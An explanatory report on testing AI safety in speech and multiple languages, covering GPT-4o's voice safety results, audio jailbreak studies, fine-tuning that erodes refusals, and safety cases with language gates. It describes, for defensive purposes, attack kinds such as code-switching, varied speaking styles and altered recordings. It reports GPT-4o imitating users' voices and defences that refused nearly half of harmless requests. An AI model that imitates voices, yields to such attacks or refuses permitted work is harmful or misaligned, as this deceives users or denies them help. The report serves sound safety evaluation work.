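Developers check speech in pieces. At 150 words a minute, a filter that needs 25 words to recognise a harmful answer would let the listener hear ten seconds of it. If the system generates speech faster than it plays it, the filter can check some of the answer before the listener hears it, which shortens or removes this exposure. A test that grades only the finished transcript, or only whether the filter eventually intervened, doesn't measure how much the listener heard.

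Interruptions cause a related problem. A caller who cuts in may hear an instruction but miss the warning that was due to follow it.

### How OpenAI turned text tests into speech

OpenAI described its reassessment in the GPT-4o system card of August 2024. It converted the requests in its existing written safety tests to speech with Voice Engine, its speech synthesiser, and played them to the model. It then graded a transcript of each spoken answer with its standard text classifier.

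The card gives two sets of scores for GPT-4o:

| | Text | Audio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers that were not unsafe, main section | 95% | 93% |
| Harmless requests not refused, main section | 81% | 82% |
| Answers that were not unsafe, appendix | 99% | 100% |
| Harmless requests not refused, appendix | 89% | 91% |

Speech was slightly less safe than text in the main section and slightly safer in the appendix. OpenAI describes the method in almost the same words both times and doesn't explain why the numbers differ or say how many requests it used. If the two forms are treated as separate samples, a difference between 95% and 93% would need about 1,100 requests in each to be statistically significant. Either set of numbers supports OpenAI's conclusion that refusals carried over well from text to speech. The card doesn't say which languages these tests used.

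OpenAI lists several limits of the method. A wrong answer may result from an error by the speech synthesiser rather than the model. Equations, code and text that depends on its layout are awkward to read aloud, so OpenAI left such tests out or rewrote the examples. Synthetic speech may also differ from real calls, which include varied intonation and emotions, background noise and other people talking over the caller. A transcript of the answer omits sound effects and sudden changes of voice.

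To check one of these limits, OpenAI repeated some tests with 27 English voice samples from speakers of both sexes and many countries. It found no difference in safety between voices. This is useful evidence about accents in English, but it doesn't cover noise or interruptions. OpenAI saw "anecdotal evidence" that poor sound, background noise and echoes made the model less safe, and it saw similar effects when someone interrupted the model. The card gives no rates for these effects.

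The card also reports progress in five African languages, including Hausa and Yoruba. OpenAI ran those tests in writing, and they measure knowledge, truthfulness and reading. The card has no safety score for spoken Hausa, but a reader could easily combine the good speech results with the improved Hausa results and assume that the model is safe in spoken Hausa.

### The people who tested it

More than 100 outside red-teamers tested GPT-4o between March and June 2024. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. OpenAI divided the work into four phases with 10, 30, 65 and 65 people, so many must have taken part more than once. The first phase used single exchanges with an early version. Only the last phase used the phone app, where testers held live conversations over several turns.

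The testers spoke 45 languages between them, but OpenAI doesn't report how many they used in testing or for how long. There were just over 100 testers, so many of the languages probably had only one or two speakers. Their work was still valuable for finding problems that a converted text test would miss, and OpenAI built several of its later measurements from what they found. But their testing can't show how often those problems occur in any one language.

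### Risks that come with a voice

During testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice in its replies. Someone who could make it do this on purpose might use it for fraud. OpenAI trained the model to use only preset voices it had made with actors, and added a classifier that checks the voice as the model speaks and stops the speech if the voice changes.

In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. Of the conversations it flagged, 96% in English and 95% in other languages contained one. Those percentages depend on how common deviations were in the test. If half of the non-English test conversations contained one, the classifier wrongly flagged about 5% of the normal ones. At that rate, if one non-English conversation in a thousand contained a deviation in ordinary use, the classifier would stop that one and about 53 normal ones. OpenAI acknowledges that the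 classifier may cut off non-English conversations unnecessarily.

A voice also reveals information about the speaker. OpenAI trained GPT-4o not to identify people by voice, while letting it recognise a famous quotation, such as the opening of the Gettysburg Address. It trained the model to refuse questions that can't be answered from a voice, such as how intelligent the speaker is, and to answer questions about accents cautiously.

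| Share handled correctly | Early version | Released version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests to identify a speaker that the model should refuse | 83% | 98% |
| Requests to identify a speaker that it should answer | 70% | 83% |
| Questions about a speaker's traits | 60% | 84% |

The last row combines questions the model should refuse with questions it should answer cautiously. The remaining 16% of errors could therefore be overconfident answers about an accent or, much worse, guesses about someone's intelligence or religion.

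OpenAI tested political persuasion on more than 3,800 people in US states without close Senate races. Audio clips voiced by GPT-4o shifted opinions 78% as much as clips voiced by people, and conversations with the model shifted opinions 65% as much as conversations with a person. A week later, the effects were 0.8% for GPT-4o's conversations and −0.72% for its clips. OpenAI rated the persuasion risk of voice as low and that of text as slightly above the threshold for medium. The study doesn't support the worry that a human-sounding voice makes the model especially persuasive about politics, at least in a short exchange. It didn't test a voice agent that asks for money or one that someone has talked to every evening for a year.

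There is much less evidence on emotional reliance. OpenAI noticed early users speaking to the model as if they had a bond with it, including one who said, "This is our last day together." The company thought a human-like voice might increase both attachment and misplaced trust. It said it would study the matter further but reported no measurements.

These results apply to a model from 2024, so anyone assessing a newer voice model needs that model's own card. OpenAI's 2024 card is a useful guide to what the newer card should contain: matched scores for typed and spoken requests, the voices and languages used in the tests, and separate results for imitating voices, identifying speakers and making inferences about them.

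### Mixed languages in speech

Code-switching, which made some models less safe in text, has also been a weak point in speech. For *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) had native speakers check translations of 100 harmful requests into French, German, Italian and Spanish. The researchers then made mixed-language versions for all ten pairs among these four languages and English, turned everything into synthetic speech, and played it to nine models. Seven of the models are open-weight, and most of those are small. The other two, GPT-4o's audio version and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are from earlier generations.

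| Share of unsafe answers | One language | English mixed with another | Two languages other than English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.7% | 2.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4o | 6.8% | 7.8% | 16.8% |
| Gemma 3n | 4.6% | 3.8% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 5.2% | 7.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 8.8% | 10.8% | 15.7% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 23.6% | 24.0% | 27.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 24.2% | 29.8% | 33.0% |
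| SALMONN 13B | 24.8% | 19.5% | 10.7% |
| Voxtral Small 24B | 46.8% | 47.8% | 49.8% |

Mixing languages had inconsistent effects on safety in tests by Ceccatelli and colleagues, although they conclude that it consistently makes models less safe. Adding English to another language raised the average rate of unsafe answers by only 0.6 points, and the rate fell for three models. Mixing two languages other than English had a larger effect on most models, but SALMONN became much safer.

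The first column also includes English, which was usually the safest language, so it is a somewhat low baseline for mixtures without English. This can explain only part of the rise for GPT-4o. Even if the model had answered every English request safely, its average in the other four languages would have been 8.5%, about half the rate for the mixtures. The same calculation for Voxtral gives 58.5%, so mixing may not have made it less safe.

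Across the nine models, refusals fell by about 12 points between the first column and the last. Unsafe answers account for less than 5 of those points and irrelevant replies for the rest, which suggests that the models often failed to follow the mixed speech. The automated grader was also least reliable on these answers, agreeing with human annotators 77% of the time, compared with 85% overall.

The table's baseline is speech in one language, so its figures measure the effect of mixing languages in spoken requests, but not how much safety the models lost in going from text to speech.

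### The way a person speaks

OpenAI's 27 voices varied in accent and sex, but OpenAI said its method might miss emotion, among other things. In *StyleBreak*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) varied emotion, age and gender in synthetic speech. They used 200 harmful requests and four small open-weight models, and ran each test five times.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues changed the wording of each request to express an emotion. Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, the safest of the four models, had given no unsafe answers to the original wording, but its average rate of unsafe answers rose to 9.1% with the emotional wording. A typed test could in principle find that weakness, since the words changed. In other experiments they kept the words and changed only the voice, and they report that this also affected safety. They ran text-only versions as a baseline, which makes it possible to separate the effects of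 wording and voice.

The most awkward finding for testers comes from a small trial with Qwen2-Audio, in which the style of speech that worked best differed from request to request. There may therefore be no single "worst voice" to add to a test. A developer who reads every request aloud in one calm voice would miss this variation, even after adding a single angry voice.

Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, sort attacks by what the attacker changes: the words, the way of speaking, the recording itself, or the model's internal representation of the sound. Text tests can cover only the words. The researchers then tried several kinds on ten open-weight models, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Their baseline is the plain spoken request, not text. The table gives averages for the ten models:

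| | No defence | Input guard | Defensive instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe, plain spoken request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Unsafe, fictional framing | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Unsafe, varied ways of speaking | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Unsafe, altered recordings | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

In the rows for varied speech and altered recordings, a request counts as unsafe if any of several versions worked. Such a figure rises with the number of attempts, like GPT-4's 79% in the 2023 translation study. Eight independent attempts, each with a 7.1% chance of success, would give 44.5% even if changing the voice had no effect. Real attempts at one request aren't independent, so this overstates the effect of repetition alone, but the 45.8% clearly doesn't measure the effect of a change in voice. The variations also included other languages.

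The guard did almost nothing against varied ways of speaking, and with it in place the models refused nearly twice as many harmless requests. The defensive instructions worked far better, but they made the models refuse even more harmless requests, almost half of them. If a developer reported only the results for plain requests, either defence would look successful.

### When harmless training weakens refusals

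Companies often train a voice model further on their own recordings, for example to help it understand their customers. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, tested how this affects the safety of three open-weight models. The table shows the share of harmful spoken requests that the models answered unsafely before and after training on random selections of harmless spoken questions and answers.

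| Model | Before | After training on 25% of the data | 50% | 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-Audio 7B | 4.6% | 5.4% | 2.9% | 32.7% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 13.9% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 0.2% | 5.2% | 12.3% | 11.0% |

Eight of the nine results were worse than before, though the effect on Kimi-Audio was erratic. When the researchers instead picked harmless recordings that resembled harmful requests, the rate reached 87% in the worst case.

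The encoders stayed unchanged, so the damage must have come from changes in the language model. Roh and colleagues found that the models still detected harm internally but had stopped refusing. Their explanation is that the models had learned to refuse from text, without reinforcement from spoken examples, so a little ordinary training on speech was enough to undo it. They also trained the models on written transcripts of the same material, and how the results compared with audio varied by model. A company therefore can't assume that a typed safety test will reveal damage done by training on speech. Adding a written safety instruction at the start of each conversation brought the unsafe rate close to zero, so it is an easy precaution, provided the company also checks for over-refusal.

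It is unclear whether any of this holds for the leading commercial voice models. The studies of speaking style, audio attacks and further training all used open-weight models, most of them small. Of the four studies, only *SpeechJBB* includes commercial models in its main results, where GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than most of the other models.

### Voice agents that perform worse outside English

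Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues at ServiceNow (2026) introduced *EVA-Bench*, a test of voice agents, which carry out tasks such as changing a booking through spoken conversation. It scores whether the agent completes the task, sticks to the facts, speaks accurately and takes turns properly. In December 2026, ServiceNow extended the test beyond English, as Bogavelli (2026) announced in *EVA-Bench Goes Multilingual*.

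Six systems attempted 213 business scenarios in nine languages, according to Le Fil IA's *EVA-Bench devient multilingue* (2026), a machine-written summary. On average, accuracy was 17 points lower than in English and conversation quality was 11 points lower. Accuracy fell by 35 points in Japanese, 26 in Korean and 6 in German. Of 384 differences from English, 153 were significantly negative.

These scores measure performance, not how often an agent refuses harmful requests, so a 35-point drop in Japanese doesn't mean that the refusal rate falls by 35 points. Poor performance can still cause harm, for instance if an agent cancels the wrong prescription.

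Scores on another benchmark, τ-voice, also vary with sound quality. QCon AI's *Benchmarking Voice Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that GPT-5 completed 85% of 278 tasks in text, while leading voice agents completed 31 to 51% of them with clean sound and 26 to 38% with realistic sound. The text and voice scores come from different systems, so the gap between them can't be attributed to speech alone. The comparison between clean and realistic sound is fairer, and it suggests that tests with clear synthetic voices overstate a voice agent's performance.

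### A minimum retest

Before releasing a voice feature, a developer should do at least the following in each language it offers:

1. Send the same harmful and harmless requests typed and spoken. For a chain, also type in the recogniser's transcripts. If the transcript draws an unsafe answer and the original text doesn't, the recogniser caused the failure.

2. Rerun a sample of the old typed tests if adding speech changed the language model's parameters.

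3. Record real people as well as using synthetic voices, with a range of ages, accents and emotions. A hundred requests from one speaker say little about other speakers. If a model fails for one speaker in ten, a tester needs 29 randomly chosen speakers for a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

4. Repeat some requests over a telephone line, with background noise and with interruptions, and include the language mixtures that users commonly speak.

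5. Test the finished product with its filters running. Measure how many seconds of a harmful answer play before the filter stops it, and how often it cuts off a harmless conversation.

6. Test for voice imitation, identifying speakers and guessing at their traits. Long conversations with volunteers, repeated over weeks, are the only practical way to look for emotional reliance.

7. Have speakers of the language listen to a sample of the recordings. Microsoft's *Audio Evaluation for Voice Agents* warns that a transcript can look complete and still miss what happened in the conversation.

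A company that later trains the model on its own recordings or replaces one part of a chain needs to repeat the first and fifth steps.

The first step can be a small test if the same requests are sent in both speech and text. Suppose a tester sends 200 harmful requests both ways, and 12 draw an unsafe answer only when spoken and 3 only when typed. The rate of unsafe answers is then 4.5 percentage points higher for speech. If speech made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur less than 4% of the time, so the developer would have good reason to examine the 12 requests that drew unsafe answers only when spoken.

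## Declaring and enforcing language and input limits in a safety case

A developer that has tested a model in some languages and input types has to state which ones and decide how its product will handle the rest. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case applies only to a given operating environment. That environment includes the languages and input types people use, so they belong in the safety case's claim.

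A safety case needs to state its language and input limits in the top-level claim, even if they appear elsewhere in the document. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers examined Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The text covered only severe harm from a model that secretly pursues its own aims inside the company, but the top-level claim left out both limits, so it seemed to rule out severe harm of any kind. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant the bare model or the model together with its tools, memory and filters.

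### A sample claim

Suppose a company runs a health-information chatbot for people who read English, Hindi or Swahili. Its claim might be:

> In tests completed on 20 November 2026, the chatbot gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of single typed requests about self-harm, illegal drugs or medical fraud in each of English, Hindi in Devanagari, Hindi in Latin letters, and standard Swahili. The tests used model version 4.2 with system prompt 17 and both safety filters running. This claim does not cover images, speech, other languages, mixed languages, or attempts to get around the safeguards.

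The company then attaches evidence to each part:

| Part of the claim | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Four forms of language | Separate results for each, using matched translations and requests by native speakers, who also checked the grader |
| Single typed requests | The test set, and a record showing that the chatbot accepts no files or audio |
| Self-harm, drugs, medical fraud | The number of requests and unsafe answers for each subject in each language |
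| Version 4.2, prompt 17, both filters | The settings during the test, compared with those of the live chatbot |
| Fewer than 1% | The sample size, the share of unsafe answers the grader misses, and the calculation |
| 20 November 2026 | A list of changes since that date |

If the grader misses half of the unsafe answers, as one grader did in Japanese, the company needs about 600 requests in each form of language, with no answers marked unsafe, to be 95% confident that the rate of unsafe answers is below 1%. If the grader marks one answer unsafe, the company needs about 950 requests. These numbers cover the three subjects together. Making a separate claim about each subject would take about three times as many requests.

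### Test, restrict or argue

People will still send this chatbot messages in Marathi and want to show it photographs of pills. For each such gap, the company can run a test, restrict the product, or argue that its existing evidence applies.

Running a test takes little computing. Most of the cost is paying people who speak the language, and it recurs with each new version of the model. Tests about weapons or cyberattacks cost far more. The Frontier Model Forum notes that designing and grading them requires native fluency and expertise in the field, that export-control law can restrict who may read the prompts, and that every additional translator or translation service could leak dangerous details.

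Restricting the product costs the company less, but it leaves users with a less useful product. A ban on photographs most hurts people who can't read the small print on a packet of pills and need the product to read it for them. Banning a language also requires a program to detect it, and that program will sometimes be wrong.

Arguing that results in one language cover another takes almost no work at first. The company might reason that its Hindi results cover Marathi because the two languages are related and both use Devanagari. There is little evidence that results carry over between languages, so the company should back the argument with a small test in Marathi. It also has to remember that the Marathi claim depends on the Hindi one and that a new model puts both in doubt.

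Many developers choose none of these. They publish a list of supported languages and leave the others to whoever uses the model.

### What supported-language lists achieve

Meta lists the supported languages for its open-weight Llama models unusually clearly. The Llama 3.2 Vision card, reproduced in NVIDIA's *llama 3.2 11b vision instruct*, names eight languages for text: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. For requests that include an image, the model supports only English, according to Clarifai's *Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct*.

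Llama 4, released in April 2025, added Arabic, Indonesian, Tagalog and Vietnamese. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* restricts image understanding to English and to five images at a time. The list therefore covers 13 of the 24 combinations of twelve languages with and without images. (Llama 4 is no longer Meta's newest open-weight model. The company released a smaller one in August 2026, as reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Launches New AI Model as Zuckerberg Champions Open-weight Push* (2026).)

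In the Llama 4 card, which NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct* reproduces, Meta calls use in any language beyond the twelve supported ones "out-of-scope", under the same heading as illegal uses. Meta adds that pretraining covered 200 languages and that developers who use unsupported languages are responsible for doing so safely. The card's line on supported languages doesn't mention the limit on images, so a developer who reads only the card could assume that the model supports image input in all twelve.

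A company building a product on Llama 4 can use the list to see which languages it must test for itself. It can't assume that the model is safe in the twelve supported languages, since Meta gives no safety score for any of them in the card. Meta also ran its tests of common uses with Llama Guard 3 filtering requests and answers, so those tests don't cover a product that leaves out the filter.

The list of twelve languages does not stop a model from answering a question in Swahili. A model whose training data included Swahili may well answer, and Meta's suggested system prompt names the twelve languages but then includes an instruction to respond in whatever language the user speaks.

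A declaration like Meta's narrows what the developer claims without changing what the model does. Unlike the developer of a self-driving car, Meta can't enforce the limits it declares, because anyone can download the model and run it. A company that hosts a model can enforce its limits, because every message passes through its servers.

Developers can also abuse a list by leaving out every language in which the model did badly. The claim would then be true but close to worthless, an example of what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", where a safety case serves only to rubber-stamp a system. A simple protection is to publish the share of real requests that fall outside the claim, so readers can see whether it is 2% or 40%.

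### Enforcing the limit

A hosted service can enforce its limits in four steps.

1. Switch off the input types that the claim doesn't cover. This needs no detection program, but the company has to close every route. If the chatbot accepts PDF documents, for example, it may also accept the photographs inside them.

2. Identify the language and script of each message. The service should do the same for each answer, because a user can ask in English for a reply in Hausa.

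3. Send messages in uncovered or uncertain languages to an extra safety check.

4. Serve the messages that pass the check, or tell the user that the service can't help in that language.

For the third step, the service could translate the message into English and run its English filter on the translation. The model should also receive the translation instead of the original. Otherwise, a mistranslation could hide a harmful request from the filter while the model still reads it. The company's English results would then apply to every correctly translated message, as with transcripts in a chained voice system. But the service would also have to translate the answer back, which takes time and could get a dose wrong.

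A multilingual safeguard model can check the original message. The classifier in *CultureGuard* worked about as well in languages it hadn't been trained on as in those it had, at least among the 20 tested. Such a model still needs its own list of tested languages, and if the company relies on it for safety, the product's claim can cover only languages on both lists.

The reply in the fourth step should be a fixed message translated by a person, since the service would otherwise generate text in a language it hasn't been tested in. It should name the languages that do work and tell the user where else to get help. If the user's message might be about suicide, the reply should give a crisis line before it mentions languages. The detection program may have misidentified the language, so the reply should appear in several languages and let users correct the error. Attackers could lie about their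 language, so the message should still go through the extra check after a correction.

### How often language identification fails

*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of eight language identification programs on web text that native speakers had labelled. It reports F1 scores, which combine how much of a language's text a program finds with how often it is right when it names that language. A perfect score is 100. The table includes only languages that each program is meant to recognise.

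| Program | Clean, translated sentences | Web text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GlotLID, which covers over 2,000 languages | 96.5 | 68.6 |
| CLD2, an older program with fewer languages | 87.8 | 79.3 |
| AfroLID, for African languages | 67.9 | 43.5 |

The two columns cover different sets of languages, so the type of text doesn't explain the whole drop. Some errors are also harmless for a gate, such as labelling Egyptian Arabic as standard Arabic when the service accepts both. But confusing Malay with Indonesian matters a great deal for Llama 4, which supports Indonesian but not Malay. Native speakers sometimes gave the same line both labels.

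General-purpose language models are not a ready substitute for a dedicated language identifier such as GlotLID. GPT-5 nearly matched GlotLID on 76 widely covered languages (91.8 against 93.5) but scored far lower on African languages (66.6 against 90.6). GlotLID's score for African languages is probably too high, because much of the test text came from the Bible, which was also a main source of its training data.

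Ortiz Suarez and colleagues also report a false positive rate of 0.1% for GlotLID in the 76 languages. This is the average chance of wrongly giving a text one particular label. Over 76 labels, it adds up to a wrong label on roughly 8% of lines, if each language supplied a similar amount of text. A developer who used 0.1% as the error rate of its gate would badly underestimate how many people the gate turns away.

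Language is harder to identify in short messages. In *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*, Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026) found that the language identifier GlotLID gave the correct language an average probability of 0.98 for a whole sentence and 0.31 for a single word. GlotLID labelled one informal English message as Norwegian.

Text that mixes languages is even harder to identify. In *DIVERS-Bench*, Ojo, Kamel and Adelani (2025) tested eight programs on ten language pairs. The best result for naming both languages was 16%, for Basque mixed with Spanish, and most results were near zero. The programs more often found only one of the two, with a strong bias towards dominant languages such as English. A gate built on them would tend to accept a mixture of Hausa and English as English.

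Radoła and colleagues did much better with a program that assigns a language to each word and limits how many languages it may use in one sentence. They tested three settings:

| Setting | Mixed sentences with both languages correct | Single-language sentences labelled correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuned for mixed text | 67% | 4% |
| Balanced | 54% | 88% |
| Tuned for single languages | 42% | 96% |

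The setting tuned for mixed text can't serve as a general gate because it finds a second language in almost everything. The balanced setting mislabels 12% of ordinary sentences, many of them clean text from a standard test set. It also took about 0.3 seconds per sentence on a desktop computer, which is tolerable in a text chat but slow for live speech. All the text was in Latin letters, and Radoła and colleagues expect less regular romanised writing, such as Arabizi, to be harder.

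### A gate on a million requests

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, and 2% are in languages its safety claim doesn't cover. Its gate catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside the claim | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Within the claim | 9,800 | 970,200 | 980,000 |
| Total | 27,800 | 972,200 | 1,000,000 |

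The gate misses 2,000 out-of-scope requests and blocks 9,800 in-scope ones, so more than a third of the requests it flags are in languages the service supports. The assumed 1% false-positive rate is optimistic for informal writing. If the gate wrongly flagged 12% of in-scope requests, it would block 117,600 of them.

The gate's mistakes wouldn't be spread evenly across requests. If it wrongly blocks 1% of in-scope requests, and 80% of those errors fall on the 5% of requests that are short or romanised, then it blocks 16% of that group and only 0.2% of the rest. A Hindi speaker who types in Latin letters could find the chatbot unreliable even though Hindi is on its list.

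The gate's value depends on how often the model would answer unsafely without it. If 1% of the out-of-scope requests ask for something harmful, and the untested model answers 20% of those unsafely, there would be 40 unsafe answers a day. The gate would prevent 36 of them and flag about 770 requests for each one it prevents. If the service declines everything the gate flags, that is a lot of refusals per unsafe answer prevented for most kinds of harm.

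But a model that is weak in a language can also give dangerous answers to innocent questions, as GPT-OSS-20B did in Hausa. If this happened with 1% of the harmless out-of-scope requests, it would add 198 dangerous answers a day, and the gate would prevent 178 of them. The gate would then flag about 130 requests for each dangerous answer it prevented. In this example, the error rate on ordinary questions matters far more than the rate of failed refusals, although most safety tests measure only refusals. A developer who has never tested the model in Hausa knows neither rate, and so has good reason to ask it a hundred ordinary health questions in Hausa before deciding whether to block the language.

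Users blocked because of their language will still need an answer. Some will ask a nurse, and some will use a chatbot with weaker safeguards. Others will get past the block by translating their question into English with software, and nobody will check the translation. Blocking a language therefore makes most sense for a narrow service where a wrong answer could injure someone and other help is available. A general chatbot would probably do less harm by serving these users with an extra check and a clear warning, and by restricting only the riskiest subjects, such as drug doses.

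A gate offers little protection against attackers. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of getting through, someone who tries ten versions of a request has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Mixing in some English would probably improve the attacker's chances. A gate therefore doesn't justify skipping adversarial tests in the languages it blocks.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

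The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar distinction in its July 2026 brief on tests for weapons and cyber risks. It suggests sorting languages into three tiers, since nobody can test all 7,000 or more in depth:

| Tier | Languages | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | A priority group, chosen by number of speakers, presence of likely attackers, variety of language families and scripts, and available data | Full depth |
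| Basic | Additional languages | Basic |
| Floor | Low-resource languages | A minimum level of safety, plus targeted research |

For jailbreaks and other adversarial tests, the Forum recommends covering more languages, because an attacker can exploit a language that hardly any customer uses. A safety case therefore needs one list of languages for ordinary use and a longer one for attacks. The chatbot in the sample claim serves people in three languages, but its developer might have to test attacks in fifty.

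The Forum doesn't say how many languages belong in each tier or what the minimum level of safety should be, so a developer could call almost any amount of testing a "floor". A defensible minimum might be 30 harmful requests in each language, enough to reveal a severe gap.

The brief also calls for separate tests of the model and the finished product, because it is unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the model, the filters around it, or both. Suppose the model without filters gives unsafe answers to 20% of harmful requests in Tagalog. If the rate for the product is 2%, the filters prevent most of the unsafe answers, and the safety case depends on keeping the filters. If it is 19%, the filters prevent very few. A developer who tested only the product and found a 2% rate would not know whether it was safe to replace the filters.

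The Forum points out that some technical knowledge exists mainly in languages other than English, so an English-only test for dangerous abilities may underestimate what a model can provide. This complicates the usual defence of such tests, that a model performs best in English. The Forum also wants testers to measure uplift against what a person could find by searching the web in the language concerned. The same answer provides more uplift when little is available in that language.

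The Forum also asks developers to break down results by language, dialect or script, type of harm and method of attack instead of giving one overall score, and to report how much the graders disagreed. The brief describes emerging practices and doesn't commit any company to them.

### When to reopen the case

Feakins and colleagues criticise much of the work on AI for concentrating on the moment of release. They say that engineers in older safety-critical industries keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until they retire the system. Starting early helps with languages because a developer that chooses which ones to support before training can include safety examples in them, whereas after testing it can only drop the languages that failed.

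*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) credits Denney, Pai and Habli with the term "dynamic safety case", meaning a case that engineers keep revising as evidence comes in. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case ask for something similar: a list of events that trigger a new assessment, a way to collect data from use, and explicit conditions under which the case stops being valid. Google DeepMind had said its case would hold for immediate successors of the model within four months, but the reviewers found this limit wasn't tied to anything measurable.

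For language and input limits, these changes should reopen the case:

| Change | What to check again |
| --- | --- |
| A new supported language | Refusals, ordinary questions, the grader and every filter in that language |
| A new input type | The image or voice tests, in each supported language |
| A new model version, or further training | Every language, including those covered only by argument |
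| A changed filter, system prompt or language gate | The finished product in each language, and the gate's errors |
| Better ability in an uncovered language | Any argument that the model's answers there are too poor to be dangerous |
| A new group of users or a new country | The share of requests outside the claim, and local laws and dangers |
| A newly discovered attack | Adversarial tests in all languages on the longer list |
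| Leaked or ageing test requests | The original results, using new requests |

The last row reflects the Forum's warning that test sets lose value as they leak into training data, often through translations that are hard to trace. It recommends keeping some requests private and replacing them on a schedule.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, uses safety performance indicators to catch changes that happen without any decision by the developer. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explains that each indicator has a threshold and belongs to one claim in the safety case, and that the claim no longer holds once the threshold is crossed. Some indicators give early warning, as a rise in Hausa messages would for a chatbot. Others count harm that has already happened, and confirmed reports of dangerous answers in Hausa would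 be of this kind.

Suppose the service in the example claims that no more than 3% of its requests are in uncovered languages. Because the gate makes mistakes, the share of requests it flags can differ from the true share. With the error rates above, the gate flags 2.78% of requests when the true share is 2%, and 3.67% when the true share is 3%. The threshold for flagged requests should therefore be 3.67% rather than 3%.

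The gate's error rates also need monitoring, but its misses are hard to find in ordinary traffic. Only about two in every thousand requests it lets through are in an uncovered language, so speakers of those languages could read a thousand and learn almost nothing about how often the gate misses one. The company would do better to send the gate a few hundred new messages each month in Hausa, Marathi and other uncovered languages, including short ones and some mixed with English, and count how many get through.
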